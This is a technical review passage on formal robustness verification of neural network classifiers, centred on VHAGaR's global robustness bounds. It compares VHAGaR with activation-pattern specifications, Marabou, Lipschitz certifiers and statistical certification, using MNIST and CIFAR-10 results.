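A box fits a slanted boundary badly, because widening one entry leaves less room for another. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) makes the same point about interval explanations and derives regions of more general shape from a logical proof. In *LEVIS*, Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024) use balls, and set each ball's radius by finding the nearest adversarial point with an exact solver. One version of their method moves the center until the ball touches at least two boundaries, and another joins many balls to cover an irregular region.

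A harder objection to any region built around a known input is that new inputs seldom fall inside it. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) show an MNIST test picture of a 1 that is more than 0.2 away from its closest training picture. That training picture has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, so no robust epsilon-ball around it can contain the test picture. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that epsilon-balls of 0.2 around known pictures covered none of the MNIST test pictures. MaRVeL's boxes are wider, but a new picture must fit within the limits at all 784 pixels, and two people's handwriting rarely matches that closely.

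They instead define the region by which neurons in the network are active. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. Pictures of the same digit tend to share a pattern even when their pixels differ greatly. In the 2022 work, a digit's pattern includes a neuron if its state is the same for a chosen share of the training pictures. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with that pattern gets the same class.

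When all training pictures of a zero had to agree, 967 of the 980 test zeros followed the pattern, but so did 20 pictures of other digits. Lowering the required agreement to 99% added neurons to the pattern, and only 775 test zeros and 1 picture of another digit followed it. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of MNIST test pictures.

The 2024 work removes neurons from a pattern one at a time, as long as the verifier can still complete the proof. On a network with four layers of 256 neurons, this cut the pattern for zero from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test zeros from 72% to 99%. It took 751 verifier calls. Geng and colleagues also accept a weaker proof that holds only for inputs that follow the pattern and lie in an epsilon-ball, so it doesn't cover a test picture that follows the pattern but lies outside the ball. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image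 classifier, but no verifier could check them.

Unlike an activation pattern, a MaRVeL box also shows how far each pixel can change before the class might change. A pattern can guarantee the class of a new picture, but a small change to that picture may flip one of the listed neurons, and the proof then no longer applies.

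## VHAGaR: a guarantee for every confidently classified input

VHAGaR's guarantee does not depend on any known picture, but it covers only inputs with a high enough margin.

### Why the guarantee needs a threshold

No useful classifier is robust at every input, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) note in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. If you blend a picture of a ship into a picture of a truck in tiny steps, the classifier switches from "ship" to "truck" at some step, so a tiny change to the picture just before that step changes its class. However small epsilon is, any classifier that uses at least two classes has inputs whose epsilon-ball contains an input it classifies differently.

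The margin is close to zero near inputs where the classifier switches class, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exclude low-margin inputs. They call a classifier delta-globally robust for a class under a given perturbation if every input whose margin for that class is at least delta keeps the class after any change the perturbation allows. VHAGaR computes the smallest such delta, called the minimal globally robust bound.

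In an invented example, a classifier's input is a single pixel *x* between 0 and 1. The margin of the class "light" is 10*x* − 4, so the pixel is classified as light when *x* is above 0.4. The perturbation can darken the pixel by up to 0.2. A pixel at 0.5 has a margin of 1, and darkening it to 0.3 changes its class. The lightest pixel whose class can change is at 0.6, with a margin of 2, because darkening it to 0.4 makes the two classes tie. Every pixel above 0.6 is safe, so the bound is 2, or strictly the next number above 2 that the computer can represent. This is a third of the largest possible margin, which is 6 at *x* = 1.

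Expressing the bound as a share of the maximum margin makes networks easier to compare, because that maximum was 3.3 on one network Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested and 147 on another.

A user can also ask about one particular mistake. If the user can accept a changed picture of a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck, they need the bound for "dog" to "truck". Covering every possible mistake requires the highest of these bounds.

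### Searching for the most confident input that can flip

A MILP solver cannot directly handle a condition that must hold for every input in a continuous range. VHAGaR instead searches for the input with the highest margin among those whose classification the perturbation can change. The perturbation cannot change the classification of any input with a higher margin, so this margin gives the bound.

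The search uses two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. Both use the exact encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. Further constraints relate the changed pixels to the original ones, require a margin of at least delta in the first copy, and require the target class to win in the second. The solver maximizes delta. VHAGaR solves one such problem for each target class.

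The second copy doubles the number of yes/no variables. If a network has 50 unstable neurons, the worst case grows from 2⁵⁰ combinations to 2¹⁰⁰. Each pixel can also take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only values near those of a known picture, so more neurons are unstable than in a check of one neighborhood.

VHAGaR reduces the work by linking matching neurons in the two copies. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4-by-4-pixel image and a perturbation that blackens the top left pixel. The first layer has four neurons, each reading a different 2-by-2 block. Three of them do not read the blackened pixel, so their values are the same in both copies, and each pair needs only one yes/no variable. The fourth gives the pixel a positive weight, so its value cannot be higher in the second copy. In the next layer, one neuron gives this value a positive weight, so its own value cannot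 be higher in the second copy either, while the other gives it a negative weight, so its value cannot be lower.

The six neurons have twelve yes/no variables across the two copies, which makes 4,096 combinations. An equal pair allows two combinations instead of four, and an ordered pair allows three, because a neuron whose value can only fall cannot switch from inactive to active. That leaves 2³ · 3³ = 216 combinations.

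If VHAGaR cannot pass a link on from the previous layer, it compares the two neurons' bounds. If the bounds overlap but could still allow a fixed order, it solves a smaller optimization problem to check whether one neuron's value is always at least as high as the other's. The links hold for every input, so adding them does not change the answer.

VHAGaR also uses a gradient search to give the solver a head start. It takes a set of dataset images and an equal number of random inputs, and selects up to 10,000 that belong to the class in question and have a wide range of margins. The search then adjusts all of them at once to raise each input's margin while keeping its changed version in the target class. In the one-pixel example, a search starting at 0.5 would move up and one starting at 0.9 would move down, and both would approach 0.6. The wide range of starting margins helps because the bound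 isn't known in advance.

The largest margin among the flippable inputs found in this search gives the solver a lower bound, so it can ignore smaller margins. VHAGaR also looks for neurons that are active in more than 95% of the flippable inputs, or inactive in more than 95%, and gives the solver those states as a suggested starting point.

The solver maintains a lower and an upper bound as it runs. The lower bound is the margin of the most confident flippable input found so far, and the upper bound is a margin above which the solver has proved that no input can flip. A user can stop the solver at any time and know that the true bound lies between the two. If it stops at 1.5 and 2.4 in the one-pixel example, inputs with a margin above 2.4 are safe, a threshold of 1.5 is too low, and the values between are undecided. On one MNIST network with 540 neurons, the two bounds met within 72 seconds,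 but with the plain encoding they were still far apart after ten minutes.

### Experiments

The main experiments used six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbations were the epsilon-ball, brightness, contrast, black squares, patches of arbitrary pixel changes, shifts, and rotation by a fixed angle. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran each test for every pair of original and target class, with a three-hour limit, and averaged the results.

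They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general neural network verifier that can check whether a classifier is robust at a given delta. They added a binary search for the smallest delta to Marabou. The table gives lower and upper bounds as percentages of the maximum margin, and its last column shows the highest margin of any image in the dataset.

| Network and perturbation | VHAGaR | Marabou | Most confident dataset image |
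|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, brightness up to 0.1 | 22–22 in 9 min | 15–154 | 73 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 3×3 patch near the center | 13–13 in 0.8 min | 24–187 | 30 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, epsilon 0.05 | 23–44 in 180 min | 3–181 | 30 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, shift by 1 to 3 pixels | 93–93 in 4 min | 5–212 | 30 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons, epsilon 0.05 | 25–25 in 5 min | 0–304 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons, brightness up to 0.1 | 17–52 in 118 min | 14–130 | 46 |
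| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons, 3×3 patch near the center | 14–22 in 51 min | 0–307 | 43 |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. With epsilon at 0.05, VHAGaR found the bound for the largest MNIST network in five minutes but timed out on one about a quarter of its size.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that the gap between the two bounds averages 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These averages appear to be raw score differences. Calculated from the percentages listed for the individual tests in the main comparison, the average gap is about 3 percentage points for VHAGaR and 210 for Marabou.

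Marabou's upper bounds were above 100% of the maximum margin in every test. No input has a margin that large, so Marabou proved no useful guarantee within three hours. This makes the reported factor of 13.1 between its upper bounds and VHAGaR's hard to interpret. Marabou did find flippable inputs, and on some networks its lower bounds came close to VHAGaR's.

Some of the published numbers also conflict. In three tests on the 550-neuron MNIST network, Marabou's lower bound is higher than VHAGaR's upper bound. For the 3×3 patch, for example, Marabou's lower bound is 24% and VHAGaR's upper bound is 13%. If Marabou found a flippable input at 24%, VHAGaR cannot have proved that none exists above 13%. The figures are averages over class pairs, and averaging over different pairs could explain the conflict, but the paper does not discuss it.

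In another experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen removed the links and the gradient search to see how much they contribute. The full VHAGaR system was on average 78.6 times as fast as the plain encoding over six tests. Almost all of this average comes from two tests, a 3×3 black square and a 3×3 patch, in which the plain encoding hit the three-hour limit and VHAGaR finished in under a minute. In the other four, VHAGaR was about two to five times as fast.

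The links produced most of the gain in those two tests, since VHAGaR took only 0.9 minutes for each without the gradient search. A 3×3 patch leaves 775 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture unchanged, so many neurons have the same value in both copies. A brightness change alters every pixel, so fewer neurons match. Adding the gradient search made VHAGaR 1.7 times as fast on average.

### Which inputs the bound covers

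A proved bound is only useful if real images have margins above it. On the 550-neuron MNIST network, the bound for a shift of one to three pixels is 93% of the maximum margin, while the most confident dataset image reaches about 30%, so the guarantee is correct but covers essentially no real image. Even for a rotation of 1°, the bound is at least 71%. For the 3×3 patch it is 13%, so the guarantee covers the dataset images with margins between 13% and 30%. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen don't report how many images fall in that range.

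In 19 of the 50 main tests, VHAGaR's upper bound was higher than the margin of the most confident dataset image. On average, the bound was 0.9 times that image's margin, or 0.69 times excluding shifts and rotations.

A comparison with sampling suggests why the bounds are so high. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also applied each perturbation to 70,000 dataset images and recorded the highest margin among those that changed class. This is only a lower bound, because an untested input with a higher margin might also change class. For the shifts it was 19%, so the dataset images with margins between 19% and 30% kept their class under every shift. VHAGaR cannot guarantee the same for a new image in that range, because some input with a margin near 93% does change class. That input's margin is about three times that of any real digit in the dataset, so the input probably doesn't look like a digit.

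Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their definition includes meaningless noise. They argue that excluding it would require a formal description of meaningful pictures, which generally doesn't exist, and that a guarantee for all inputs also holds for the meaningful ones. But noise inputs can push the threshold so high that no meaningful picture reaches it.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) warns of a more extreme case, in which no input reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee covers nothing. VHAGaR's users can rule this out by comparing the bound with the maximum margin. To find out whether the guarantee matters in practice, they also need the margins of the images they expect to classify.

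The bounds can still show where a network is weak. For a 5×5 black square near the center, the bound is a raw margin of 2 for turning a 5 into a 4 and 13 for turning it into a 0. So the square cannot turn a 5 with a margin of 6 into a 4, but the proof does not rule out turning it into a 0. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also moved a 4×4 patch across the whole image for the digit 0. The network was most vulnerable near the center, where the digit is, but some patches in the background could also change the class.

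### Other global guarantees

Earlier exact methods, including work by Wang and colleagues in 2022, compute how much a network's outputs can change under a perturbation. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this does not determine whether the class changes. The result still gives a safe threshold, because if no score can move by more than 0.5, an input with a margin above 1 must keep its class. This threshold may be higher than necessary, since the largest change may happen on inputs that are far from changing class. Research on properties that compare two runs of a network continues, for example in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

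Training can keep such a threshold low. Tobler and colleagues build on a method that computes a limit on how fast the margin can change with the input. In the one-pixel example, the margin changes by 10 per unit, so darkening by 0.2 lowers it by at most 2, the same bound VHAGaR would find. For a deep network, the certifier multiplies the limits for each layer, and the product can be far too high unless training keeps it down. After computing these limits, the certifier can check each answer almost instantly. The method covers changes up to a given distance from the input, so it has no tighter limit for a particular change such as brightness.

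Tobler and colleagues also show that a bug in a verifier's code can make its guarantees false. They found one in an earlier certifier for such networks and built an MNIST network to exploit it. The certifier certified 98.42% of the test pictures as correctly classified and robust, yet the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 pictures. They then wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself, but some rounding problems remain elsewhere.

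*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) replaces the margin with softmax confidence. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives the threshold a fixed scale. With two classes, a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of 1.1. The method also uses two copies of the network and runs on Marabou, but it has to approximate the softmax function. The error is tiny with two classes but can reach about 0.5 with ten, half the scale, which would make the method hard to use on MNIST.

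They tested networks of up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data. A credit-risk network was robust above a confidence of 0.75. They used the same approach to check whether changing a person's ethnicity could change a prediction of reoffending. It could at a confidence of 0.99, and they could prove that it made no difference only above 0.999.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports proofs on a network with more than 500 inputs. Some of them prove a weaker property, which applies only when the classifier is confident about both the original and the changed input. This property allows an input to change class if the classifier is unsure of its new answer.

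*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee for much larger networks. The method draws a large random sample of inputs, measures how robust the classifier is around each one, and infers how robust it is at each level of confidence. The sample size does not depend on the size of the network or the image. In one setting, they used 989,534 noisy copies of dataset images to guarantee, with 99% probability, that fewer than 1% of sufficiently confident inputs are less robust than inferred.

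Blohm and colleagues' largest network had 9.5 million parameters. Results on separate test images agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs. Because the sample resembles real data, strange noise inputs hardly affect the result, which avoids VHAGaR's main weakness, but rare failures remain possible. On the largest network, the team also measured robustness with a gradient attack, which can miss adversarial examples.

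Blohm and colleagues write that exact methods for global robustness, including VHAGaR, handle networks with "only hundreds of parameters". This understates the size of the networks VHAGaR can handle. Its smallest network has 20 neurons, but the first layer alone has 7,840 weights, which connect 784 pixels to ten neurons. The gap to 9.5 million parameters is still very large.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) compute a similar bound for privacy in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers via iDP Verification*. If an input is classified with a margin above this bound, removing any one record from the training data cannot change the predicted class. Their system, LUCID, adds noise only to answers with margins at or below the bound. This lowered accuracy by 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for existing private training methods that protect every possible training set.
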